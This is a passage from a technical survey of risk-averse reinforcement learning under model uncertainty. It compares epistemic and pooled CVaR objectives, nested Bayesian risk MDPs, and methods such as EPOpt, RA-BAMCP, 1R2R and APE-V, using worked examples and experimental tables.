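|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many simulators, $\alpha = 1$ | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
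| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on many simulators, without CVaR, produced most of the improvement in the mean. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 then reduced the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Lowering it further to 0.05 barely improved the tail, perhaps because each update then uses only 12 episodes. The percentiles are taken over points on a test grid, which gives extreme settings more weight than the training distribution does, so they don't estimate the CVaR that the method optimises.

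To test an effect missing from the simulators, Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 and only the other three settings varied, then ran it at other masses. The policy coped with a broad range of masses, much better than one trained on a single simulator but less well than one trained with varying mass. A gait that tolerates unexpected friction apparently also tolerates some unexpected weight. This is encouraging, but the objective doesn't ensure it, because a mass with probability zero in the training distribution has no effect on the CVaR.

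The last experiment tested the fifth step on a target robot whose mass and friction were far from the likely region of the initial distribution. After five episodes on the target, the method had found a policy with a return above 2,500, roughly what Hopper earns by moving forward for a whole episode without falling. After 11 episodes the policy was good, and TRPO trained from scratch on the target would need more than 20,000 episodes to match it. This comparison doesn't count the thousands of simulated episodes used to train each new policy. All the targets were also simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on a physical robot.

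### When single episodes stand in for expected returns

EPOpt's stated objective is an epistemic CVaR, which ranks simulators by the policy's expected return and averages the lowest fraction. The algorithm, however, runs one episode per simulator and ranks the returns of those single episodes. The worst 24 episodes can then include unlucky runs in good simulators, so the algorithm improves pooled CVaR instead.

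This can change which policy the algorithm picks. Suppose policy A has no randomness within a model, and its expected return varies across models with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. Policy B has an expected return of 11 in every model, but individual episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the normal formula gives epistemic CVaRs of 1.2 for A and 11 for B, so B is better. If we rank single episodes instead, A stays at 1.2 and B drops to −3.0, so the algorithm picks A.

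Averaging several episodes in each model reduces the leak. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the expected return across models and $\sigma^2$ the variance within a model. The average of $n$ episodes, each in the same sampled model, has variance

$$\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Policy B overtakes A at $n = 3$. Whenever the returns are normal, the margin is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)}$. For the earlier bet with a Beta(6, 4) posterior and one episode per model, this factor is 1.05 if the gambler plays 100 rounds and 1.41 if he plays ten. The ten-round game needs ten episodes per model to bring the factor down to 1.05.

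Picking the worst models from single episodes and then re-evaluating them with fresh episodes gives too high a CVaR, because some of the selected models are better ones that had an unlucky episode. In the ten-round bet, the epistemic CVaR is −3.2 by the normal formula. The selected episodes average −5.3, and fresh episodes in the same models average −1.7. These two averages bracket the true value, so the gap between them shows whether it is worth running more episodes per model.

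The leak was probably small in the EPOpt experiments, because the physics is deterministic and only the starting positions and the policy's own random actions make episodes differ within a simulator. For the final Hopper policy at $\alpha = 0.1$, the 10th percentile of returns within each simulator was close to the expected return. The policy's robustness therefore mostly reflects caution about the physics. On a problem with noisy demand or traffic, the same algorithm will also make the policy quite cautious about noise.

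### Caution that follows the posterior

All these methods apply CVaR once, to the expected return of the whole episode. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, apply it at every step and update the posterior in between. For rewards instead of their costs, the value of a two-step problem is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{M_0\sim\mu_0}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{M_0}\Big[r_0+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{M_1\sim\mu_1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{M_1}[r_1]\big)\Big]\Big),$$

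where $\mu_0$ is the posterior at the start and $\mu_1$ is the posterior after the first outcome. As in epistemic CVaR, luck is averaged out within each model before the CVaR compares models. Longer problems repeat the pattern, which gives a dynamic programming equation, a rule for computing values backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(s,\mu)=\max_a\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{M\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}\big[r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\big]\Big).$$

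Here $\mu'$ is the posterior after the transition. As in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the posterior is part of the state, so the planner can account for the information each action will provide.

Lin and colleagues' main reason for nesting is time consistency. A plan is time-consistent if it still looks best when the planner recalculates later with the information available by then. Suppose a new pesticide works 80% of the time in a good model and 20% of the time in a bad one, and the farmer considers both models equally likely. After a free trial on one plot, which either succeeds or fails, the farmer decides whether to treat the whole farm. Treating earns 10 if the pesticide works and loses 10 if it fails, so it is worth 6 on average in the good model and −6 in the bad one. Not treating is worth 0. Let $\alpha = 0.5$.

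The plan to treat only after a successful trial is worth $0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$ in the good model and $0.2 \times (-6) = -1.2$ in the bad model. The worst half of the models is the bad one, so the static epistemic CVaR is −1.2, and the farmer decides never to treat. If the trial then succeeds, the probability of the good model rises to 0.8, and the worst half of the posterior consists of probability 0.2 on the bad model and 0.3 on the good one. The CVaR of treating is now $(0.2 \times (-6) + 0.3 \times 6)/0.5 = 1.2$, so a farmer who recalculates at this point will treat, contrary to the original decision.

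The dynamic programming equation is solved backwards. After a success, treating is worth 1.2. After a failure, the worst half contains only the bad model, so the farmer doesn't treat and the value is 0. Before the trial, the expected value is $0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.96$ in the good model and $0.2 \times 1.2 = 0.24$ in the bad one, which makes the nested value 0.24. The farmer plans to treat after a success and has no reason to change that plan when one occurs.

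The dual form explains the disagreement. In the static problem, an adversary distorts the prior once. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it can double the probability of the bad model from 0.5 to 1, and a farmer who is certain of the bad model learns nothing from a trial. In the nested problem, the adversary gets a new budget after each observation but starts from the undistorted posterior, so a good trial result can still affect the farmer's decision.

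### What the nested value leaves out

The farmer's nested value is 0.24, but the plan's expected return in the worst half of models is −1.2. Lin and colleagues derive an inequality implying that the nested objective is at least as cautious as the static one, although they state the reverse in the next sentence. Their derivation replaces later costs with their average under the updated posterior. This is valid if the second step uses a new model drawn from that posterior, but the farmer uses the same pesticide on the plot and on the farm, so the model stays the same. In the bad model, a misleading success leads to a treatment that loses 6 on average, which the replacement turns into a gain of 3.6. The nested objective can therefore be less cautious than the static one about an error that persists.

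The nested calculation can also be far more cautious than the static one. Suppose a delivery route has 100 road segments, and the average time on each has an independent normal posterior with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The total has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so the static margin at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 17.6 minutes. The nested calculation applies a margin of 1.755 minutes to every segment, or 175.5 in total, as if all 100 estimates were wrong in the same direction. To get the static margin from the nested recursion, the planner would have to use a level of about 0.91 at each step. When one unknown affects every step, as in the 100-round bet with a fixed posterior, adding up the margins is correct and the two values agree.

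Discounting limits the build-up but doesn't prevent it. If each step subtracts a margin $m$, the total is $m/(1-\gamma)$, or $100m$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form as part of a theorem on how the value converges to the truth. In that form, the margins of all future states add up along the policy's trajectories. Benyamine and colleagues point out that nested values can also depend on the order in which the rewards arrive.

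The static objective has no comparable recursion. Whether a model belongs to the worst tenth depends on the policy's expected return over the whole episode, including branches that the planner did not reach, so the planner can't determine this by looking only at what follows the current state. If the adversary's weights on the models were known, the problem would become ordinary Bayes-adaptive planning with a distorted prior. But the right weights depend on the policy, so the two must be found together. Chen and Bowling treat this as a game and solve it by repeated sampling.

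### Computing the nested solution

The nested problem still takes a lot of computation, because it has a value for every combination of state and posterior. Lin and colleagues solved an inventory problem with a capacity of 15 units, six periods and one unknown demand rate by putting the posterior on a fine grid. This took 49 minutes on average, compared with under 3 seconds for planning with the estimated rate. Their approximation, based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, took under 4 minutes. It fixes the formula's threshold for each period, which leaves only expectations to compute, and then adjusts the thresholds by gradient descent.

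They planned from 100 datasets of ten demand records each, with CVaR over the worst 60% of models, and then computed the cost of each policy under the true demand rate.

| Method | Mean cost | Variance across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR, exact | 81.6 | 5.2 |
| Nested CVaR, approximate | 83.6 | 12.8 |
| Estimated demand rate | 84.4 | 54.2 |
| Distributionally robust | 99.8 | 0 |

The distributionally robust method guards against the worst distribution in a set. The nested policies cost slightly less on average than the policy based on the estimate, and they depended much less on which ten records the manager had.

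Part of this advantage may come from learning during the six periods, which the policy based on a single estimate cannot do. A betting experiment in the same paper suggests this. In 40 of 100 datasets, the estimated win rate was so low that the estimate-based gambler never bet, although betting was profitable. The nested gambler also held back at first but began to bet after seeing more rounds, and its advantage depended on how much data the gamblers started with. A Bayes-adaptive planner that maximises the average return would also have learned, but Lin and colleagues did not include one, so their experiments don't separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of learning.

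### Holding the posterior fixed and solving again

Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, make the nested problem much smaller by leaving the posterior out of the state. While the planner solves the problem, the posterior $\mu$ stays fixed:

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{M\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big).$$

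Each application of the right-hand side shrinks the difference between any two value functions by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Repeated application therefore converges to a single solution, and one policy that depends only on the physical state is optimal at every time step of an infinite horizon. When new data arrives, the planner updates the posterior and solves again, starting from the previous values.

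In the pesticide example, this planner evaluates the treatment with the prior, gets −6, and plans not to treat. If the trial then succeeds, it solves the problem again and switches to treating. Lin and colleagues' planner makes the same decision, but its initial plan already accounts for what the trial might show. Their farmer would therefore pay up to 0.24 for the trial, while a farmer with a fixed posterior would pay nothing. This difference matters less in Wang and Zhou's setting, because someone else's policy collects the data and the learner cannot influence it.

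Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state by repeated small corrections. For every correction, it draws models from the posterior and averages over the worst fraction of them. This average is biased when the number of draws is finite, so the algorithm draws one more model for a state-action pair whenever a new batch of data contains nothing about that pair, and the bias disappears over time.

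### Choosing between them

Recent work has mostly used nested formulations for computational reasons. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) covers controllers that replan at every step. Its original objective is intractable because parameter uncertainty is coupled with random disturbances, so the method uses a nested version that the paper describes as more cautious. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* replaces the CVaR at each step with a quantile. This returns to Delage and Mannor's percentile in a form that is much easier to solve, because each step needs only the quantile of one number. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) still describes computing nested risk measures as a significant challenge for Bayesian risk MDPs.

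Methods that do not depend on a recursion over states are also progressing. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure, the class that includes CVaR, to the posterior and optimises the policy by gradient steps. The paper proves that the error falls with the square root of both the number of steps and the number of samples per gradient.

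For a controller that stays fixed after training, such as a robot policy from a simulator with a few uncertain settings, the static objective is the natural choice because it measures what the operator cares about. An EPOpt-style algorithm can optimise it if every sampled model gets enough episodes. Lin and colleagues' version makes sense when the policy can learn during the episode, the horizon is short and the unknowns are few enough to track. For long-running systems that receive data in batches, Wang and Zhou's version needs far less computation, but using a level of 0.1 at every step will usually be too cautious if each state has its own unknown probabilities.

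A planner who uses either nested version should still compute the static epistemic CVaR of the finished policy on freshly drawn models. For the farmer's plan, the result is −1.2 instead of 0.24. If that risk is too high, the farmer can require three successful trials in a row before treating the farm. This reduces the expected loss in the bad model to about 0.05 and still earns about 3.1 in the good one.

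## Optimising the tail of the pooled return

Pooled CVaR is the average return of the worst episodes, whether a bad model or bad luck caused them. How to optimise it depends on whether the policy can keep learning after deployment. A taxi driver who finds the highway jammed can change route for the rest of the day, but a controller trained on recorded data usually keeps following the same rule.

### Moving the posterior into the state

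The Bayes-adaptive MDP turns doubt about the model into ordinary randomness. Its state is a pair $(s,h)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $h$ is the history of the episode so far. The history determines the posterior, and the probability of the next state is an average over that posterior:

$$T^+(s'\mid s,h,a)=\int T_M(s'\mid s,a)\,p(M\mid h)\,dM .$$

The rewards stay the same. For the gambler with a Beta(6, 4) posterior, the chance of winning the next round moves from 6/10 to 7/11 after a win and to 6/11 after a loss. Returns in this larger process have the same distribution as if someone had drawn one model at the start and kept it. Since all the probabilities in the larger process are known, the pooled CVaR of the original problem equals the return CVaR of the larger process.

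A policy for this process can respond to what it observes, which limits the gambler's losses even without risk aversion. If the gambler in the 100-round bet may quit at any time and does so when 10 behind, the loss never exceeds 10. More than a tenth of games reach that point, so the pooled CVaR at level 0.1 is −10, compared with −36.4 for a gambler who commits to all 100 rounds. The posterior mean falls to one half once losses exceed wins by two, so even a gambler who only maximises expected return would quit after a bad enough start. Any test of a cautious adaptive planner therefore has to separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of learning.

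### One budget for bad models and bad luck

In the dual form that Rigter and colleagues proved for pooled CVaR, the adversary can interfere twice. Before the episode, the adversary multiplies the probability of each model $M$ by a factor $\delta(M)$. During the episode, the adversary multiplies each transition probability within that model by a factor $\xi_M$. The new probabilities must still sum to one, and for every model and every trajectory

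$$\delta(M)\,\xi_M(s_0,a_0,s_1)\cdots\xi_M(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\;\le\;\frac1\alpha .$$

For a fixed policy, the lowest expected return that this adversary can produce is the pooled CVaR at level $\alpha$.

The proof resembles the one for a single model, with one extra step. Given the worst reweighting of the trajectories, the adversary first sets $\delta(M)$ to the average weight within model $M$, then assigns the rest of the reweighting to the transitions as before.

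The farmer's untested pesticide, which works 80% of the time in the good model and 20% of the time in the bad one, shows how the adversary divides the budget. Treating the farm earns 10 or loses 10. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the budget is 2, and the adversary can use it like this:

| | Probability of the model | Probability of failure | Product of the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 0.5 → 0.2 (× 0.4) | 0.2 → 1 (× 5) | 2 |
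| Bad model | 0.5 → 0.8 (× 1.6) | 0.8 → 1 (× 1.25) | 2 |

Failure is now certain, so the pooled CVaR is −10. An adversary who could change only the probabilities of the models would make the bad model certain, which gives the epistemic CVaR of −6. The pooled adversary lowers the expected return further by leaving some probability on the good model and using the rest of the allowed reweighting to make failure certain under both models.

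### Searching the game tree

Rigter and colleagues find a policy with RA-BAMCP, a tree search in which a planner plays against this adversary. The adversary now reweights the averaged transition probabilities $T^+$, which has the same effect as reweighting models and transitions separately. The planner chooses an action, the adversary chooses how to reweight the possible next states within the remaining budget, and the simulation draws one of them. Over repeated simulations, the search favours actions that it has rarely tried or that have led to good results, meaning high returns for the planner and low returns for the adversary.

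The adversary has infinitely many possible reweightings, so the search starts with one and adds others slowly. The number of reweightings grows roughly as the fifth root of the number of visits, reaching about ten after 100,000 visits. The search chooses which reweighting to add next using a Gaussian process fitted to the results so far. The planner runs 100,000 simulations before its first move and 25,000 before each later one.

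BAMCP, the risk-neutral search on which the method builds, draws one model at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. This avoids computing a posterior at every node of the tree. RA-BAMCP cannot do this because it needs the averaged transition probabilities to keep the adversary within its budget. It therefore needs a posterior that is quick to update, such as a Beta or a Dirichlet.

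### Betting and driving

Besides the six-round betting game, Rigter and colleagues tested the search on a driving problem, again over 2,000 episodes with true models drawn from the prior. A car earns 80 for reaching its destination, minus the travel time. There are four types of road, and each section can be fast, medium or slow. A section of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, while a section of lane takes 7, 7 or 8. Each road type has a Dirichlet prior over the three speeds, with parameters 1, 1 and 0.4.

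The main baseline optimises the CVaR of the return in the averaged model. Each column of the table gives the CVaR at the level in its heading, which is also the level the risk-averse planners optimised for.

| Planner | Learns during the episode | Betting, 0.03 | Betting, 0.2 | Driving, 0.03 | Driving, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | yes | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Return CVaR on the averaged model | no | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
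| Policy gradient for pooled CVaR | yes | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| BAMCP, for expected return | yes | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

In the betting game at level 0.03, RA-BAMCP's average return was 10.00, which is the player's starting money, so the planner in effect refused to bet. Refusing to bet requires no learning during the game, so the gap between 9.98 and 0.00 comes from accounting for uncertainty about the model. This protection came with a lower average return than the baseline's 15.72 and BAMCP's 59.36.

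The comparison in the driving problem is harder to interpret because the baseline cannot learn. Under the prior, a section of highway takes 4.25 units of time on average and a section of main road takes 4.67. After one slow section of highway, the probability of another rises from 17% to 41%, and the expected time for a highway section rises to 8.3. A planner that updates its posterior then has a reason to leave the highway, but the baseline still uses the prior estimate of 4.25.

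BAMCP partly separates the two effects because it learns but is not cautious. At level 0.2, learning alone gave a CVaR of 21.46, caution alone gave 20.42, and both together gave 27.76. At level 0.03, caution accounted for most of the improvement, and learning alone reached only 5.56. The experiment lacks a planner that optimises pooled CVaR without learning. Such a planner would show how much of the remaining gap comes from using the whole posterior instead of its average.

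RA-BAMCP is also slow, taking three to five minutes of computation per driving episode with a horizon of ten steps. The policy gradient method took about ten hours to train and did slightly better in driving at level 0.03, but it got stuck on poor policies in other cases.

### A flaw in the recursion

The game formulation extends Chow and colleagues' recursion for a known MDP, which tracks the remaining budget through a running risk level $y$:

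$$V(s,y)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}\xi(s')\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big].$$

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this recursion can fail to find the best policy, however fine the grid of levels is. Researchers had long believed that a fine enough grid was sufficient.

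Their counterexample has one decision. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. Let $\alpha = 0.5$. The adversary first chooses a new probability for state 1, which in this example is also the agent's risk level there. The table gives the values for three of the adversary's choices.

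| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Value if the agent gambles | Value if the agent plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

Each policy's true CVaR is the lowest value in its column over all of the adversary's choices. That is −14 for gambling and 0 for playing safe, so the agent should play safe. The recursion instead lets the agent pick the better action after the adversary has moved. The adversary's best choice is then 0.6, which gives a value of 4.

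No policy achieves this value. The adversary can hurt the safe policy only by making state 1 certain, but in the recursion the agent would then gamble. A deployed agent sees no such move and must choose one action for state 1. The two actions have equal value at the adversary's best choice, so an agent following the recursion also has no reason to avoid the gamble, which has a CVaR of −14.

Godbout and Durand explain that the error can occur only when a policy's actions depend on the running risk level. The recursion's value is then an upper bound on the policy's true CVaR and can be too high. They also disprove the claim that a single run of the recursion provides the best policy for every starting level. In their example, the best policies for starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at a running level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend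 training a separate policy for the level that matters.

The flaw carries over to the Bayesian game, because an ordinary MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP with only one possible model. Hau and colleagues list the RA-BAMCP work among those whose optimality claims fail. The shared-budget result still holds, since it concerns a fixed policy. The error arises when the planner chooses actions based on the remaining budget. The measured returns in betting and driving also remain valid, because they come from playing episodes. However, a better policy may exist, and the value computed by the search may be too high. It is therefore safer to estimate the finished policy's CVaR by simulation.

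An older approach avoids the problem. It starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, fixes a threshold $z$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[z-\frac1\alpha\max(0,\,z-Z)\Big]$$

with the reward collected so far as part of the state. It then searches over $z$. In the counterexample, $z = 10$ gives −14 for the gamble and 0 for playing safe, so the agent correctly plays safe. For a Bayes-adaptive problem, the state needs the posterior as well as the running total. In the betting game, the player's money already is the running total, so the search over $z$ is the only addition. Each threshold requires only an expected value, which means that a tree search could again draw one model per simulation. The difficulty is that in most problems the running total is continuous and has no natural bounds, while a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. This is why the flawed recursion was attractive in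 the first place.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A planner that updates its posterior during the episode is too slow for a robot with continuous states. *One Risk to Rule Them All*, by the same three researchers, presents 1R2R, a simpler algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. 1R2R does not update the posterior after learning it from the dataset, and its policy depends only on the current state.

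The algorithm trains an ensemble of dynamics models and uses it to simulate short trajectories. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the ensemble generates several candidate next states. The algorithm ranks the candidates with a value function, which estimates the future return from each state, and picks one at random from the worst fraction $\alpha$. With ten candidates and $\alpha = 0.5$, it picks each of the five lowest-valued states with probability one fifth. A standard learning algorithm trains the policy and the value function on these pessimistic transitions together with the real data.

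This is nested risk, which has a valid recursion, so the flaw in the static version does not affect it. The candidates come from the whole ensemble, so they spread out when the environment is noisy and also when the models disagree. (A single draw of a yes-or-no outcome does not reveal disagreement, but here the models disagree about where the next state lies.)

A one-step example in *One Risk to Rule Them All* shows both effects. The action is a number, and the reward is the value of the next state. An ordinary agent chooses 1, which lies outside the data, because the models extrapolate optimistically. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest average reward, but its outcomes are noisy. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the cautious agent chooses −0.35, where there is data and the noise is low.

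For normal distributions, the paper derives the size of the penalty. Suppose each model predicts a next state with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the models' means have standard deviation $\sigma_E$ around a common mean $\mu_0$. Suppose also that the value function is linear near $\mu_0$ with slope $K$. Then Corollary 4.3 gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\big)=V(\mu_0)-\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

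Because the variances add under the square root, noise can mask uncertainty about the model. The table gives the penalty at $\alpha = 0.1$ with a slope of 1.

| Noise $\sigma_A$ | Penalty without model doubt | Penalty with $\sigma_E = 4$ | Extra penalty for model doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 1.4 |

The same disagreement between models adds a penalty five times as large in a noiseless environment as in a very noisy one. In a noisy environment, the objective therefore favours actions with plenty of data less strongly over equally noisy ones with little data. As data accumulates, the total penalty approaches that of the noise alone.

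Because nested risk is hard to interpret, the researchers judged the finished policies by static CVaR on the stochastic tasks. They chose the level and the length of the simulated trajectories by testing policies in the real environment. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, someone who has only a fixed dataset cannot tune a method this way.

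### Removing the ensemble or the risk aversion

Two ablations (versions of the algorithm with one part removed) help separate the two sources of risk. One replaces the ensemble with a single model, leaving only the caution about that model's noise. The other keeps the ensemble but samples next states without reweighting them.

The researchers tested both versions on two stochastic tasks. In the first, an agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, while the exchange rate fluctuates. In the second, an agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies randomly. The table gives CVaR at level 0.1 and the average return, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

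| Version | Currency, CVaR | Currency, average | HIV, CVaR | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 1R2R | 64.0 ± 1.9 | 78.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 1.9 |
| Single model | 61.3 ± 3.0 | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 47.3 ± 12.4 | 64.3 ± 17.0 |
| No risk aversion | 31.4 ± 4.6 | 99.7 ± 1.3 | 41.2 ± 21.9 | 56.7 ± 30.1 |

In the currency exchange task, the main risk is the exchange rate itself. Removing the risk aversion halves the CVaR and raises the average by about 21 points, which is the usual trade-off between tail and average. Removing the ensemble loses only 2.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance with five runs per version. The results are good evidence that the algorithm guards against noise, but almost no evidence that it guards against model error.

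In the HIV results, by contrast, the average return falls along with the CVaR when risk aversion is removed, so the agent gains nothing by taking more risk. The results also vary much more between training runs. This suggests that some runs produced policies that exploited errors in the model, and that both the ensemble and the reweighting made such failures less likely. The differences in CVaR are smaller than the spread between runs of the reduced versions, so the sizes of the two effects are uncertain.

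The results for RAMBO, another method in the same comparison, support this reading. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that RAMBO trains the dynamics model to be pessimistic about actions outside the data but does not penalise noise. RAMBO's CVaR was 52.5 on the HIV task, almost as high as that of 1R2R, and 28.7 in currency exchange, slightly below that of the version of 1R2R without risk aversion. Pessimism about the model was apparently enough for the HIV task but did not help in currency exchange.

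The simulated robots in D4RL have deterministic physics, so any trouble there comes from model error. On the Hopper and Walker datasets recorded from random actions, at least one training run diverged (its value estimates grew without limit) when the researchers removed the risk aversion, and the same happened when they replaced the ensemble with a single model. The single-model version is still an imperfect test of caution about the model, because a network's noise estimate can include the network's own errors.

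An ensemble can also help without risk aversion. On the Hopper dataset that mixes mediocre and expert behaviour, the full algorithm scored 81.6, the version without risk aversion scored 88.6, and the version with a single model scored 45.8. Training on several models seems to have mattered more here than risk aversion, although the scores varied by 13 to 23 points between runs.

1R2R is weaker on mixed datasets. With strong random forces applied to the Walker robot and a mixture of mediocre and expert data, it had a CVaR of 10.8. TD3+BC, which has no dynamics model and stays close to the recorded actions, reached 60.2. The researchers note that methods with a learned model tend to do worse on such mixtures.

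### Adapting instead of avoiding

1R2R trains a policy to avoid what the dataset leaves uncertain, but Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that a policy should often investigate it. Their policy can use the history of the episode, and they maximise its average return over the posterior, which amounts to solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP without the CVaR.

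In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture indicates the right door, but the agent sometimes misreads it. When that happens, a policy that depends only on the current state keeps trying the same locked door for the rest of the episode. Pessimism cannot fix this, but an adaptive policy tries another door. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems even the best policy without memory does far worse than the best adaptive one.

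Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions and gives each member a weight. During an episode, it lowers the weights of members whose predictions do not fit the observations so far, and the policy takes the current weights as an input. In the room with four doors, APE-V often succeeded even if only one member had predicted the right door from the picture. A pessimistic policy did much worse, because a single mistaken member was enough to make the right door look bad. CVaR over a small ensemble can have the same problem, because the worst member may determine the value.

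The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version. With only 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31% and the pessimistic version 23%. On the five D4RL datasets in the main comparison, APE-V's average score was 81.1, compared with 80.0 for the pessimistic method on which it builds. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that these robot datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses for the policy to choose between.

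Ni and colleagues extended the idea with NEUBAY, which trains a policy with memory on an ensemble of dynamics models without penalising uncertainty. It simulates long trajectories, often of 64 to 512 steps, and stops when the models' predictions differ too much. Long trajectories help because they make the return depend more on simulated rewards and less on a value function that tends to overestimate returns. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data, and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. These results show that a good average return does not require pessimism, but they provide little evidence about the tail because the objective and the scores are both averages.

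The driving experiment is more informative about the tail. BAMCP is a risk-neutral adaptive planner of the kind that Ghosh and colleagues recommend. It had the best average return, at 50.16, but its CVaR at level 0.03 was 5.56, compared with 23.51 for RA-BAMCP. Learning during the episode does not prevent losses that occur before the agent has learned enough to avoid them, and it cannot remove noise.

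Caution about the model can also prevent learning. Suppose an agent has 100 attempts and knows that option A succeeds half of the time, but has no data on option B and a uniform prior on its success rate. One plan tries B ten times, stays with B after six or more successes, and switches to A otherwise. This plan averages 60.2 successes, compared with 50 for A alone. In the worst tenth of models, however, B succeeds about 5% of the time and the plan averages only 45.5 successes. At any level up to 0.5, every plan that tries B has a lower epistemic CVaR than A alone, because B is worse than A in half of the models. An agent that maximises epistemic CVaR at such a level therefore never tries B.

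Whether this refusal is sensible depends on how long the policy will be in use and how much harm a failed attempt does. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends adaptive policies when they will continue to improve through interaction. If the 100 attempts are catalogue mailings, finding a better option is worth ten poor ones. If a failed attempt destroys the robot, the remaining attempts cannot happen, and the average of 60.2 is irrelevant.

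## Setting separate levels of caution for noise and for model doubt

Pooled CVaR has a single level, so a planner that uses it to guard against bad luck applies the same caution to model uncertainty, even though the right amount may differ. The farmer's savings and debts determine how bad a season the farmer can survive, and more weather records do not change that. Caution about the model of a new pesticide should depend on how many trials support it and whether there is time for another. If trials are cheap, the farmer may even favor an untested product, because it might turn out to be better.

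### Weighting the two parts of the spread

A simple way to treat the sources differently is to penalise each part of the variance separately. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, began with a penalty on model doubt alone. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, their policy minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[c_t]+w\;\mathrm{SD}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid M]\big)\Big),$$

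where $\mathrm{SD}_M$ is the standard deviation over the posterior. To estimate it, they draw 50 models and simulate 25 episodes in each. They average the cost at each step within each model, which removes most of the noise, and then measure how much the 50 averages differ.

The penalty can be justified as a bound on model bias, defined as the gap between the true and the predicted expected cost, summed over the steps. If the true model is itself a draw from the posterior, the expected gap at each step is an average absolute deviation, which is never larger than the standard deviation. With $w = 1$, the penalty is therefore an upper bound on the expected model bias, but this bound fails if the posterior excludes the true model.

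Depeweg and colleagues tested the method on a simulated industrial plant with noisy dynamics. The controller that collected the data mostly kept two of the plant's three settings between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the models' predictions outside that range were based on little data. Penalising model doubt gave better trade-offs between cost and model bias than penalising the total standard deviation. This is partly because the score counted only average cost and model bias, so policies got no credit for avoiding noise.

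*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), by the same group, added a separate weight for noise. A planner can then set that weight to 0 when luck averages out over many episodes and raise it when a single bad outcome matters.

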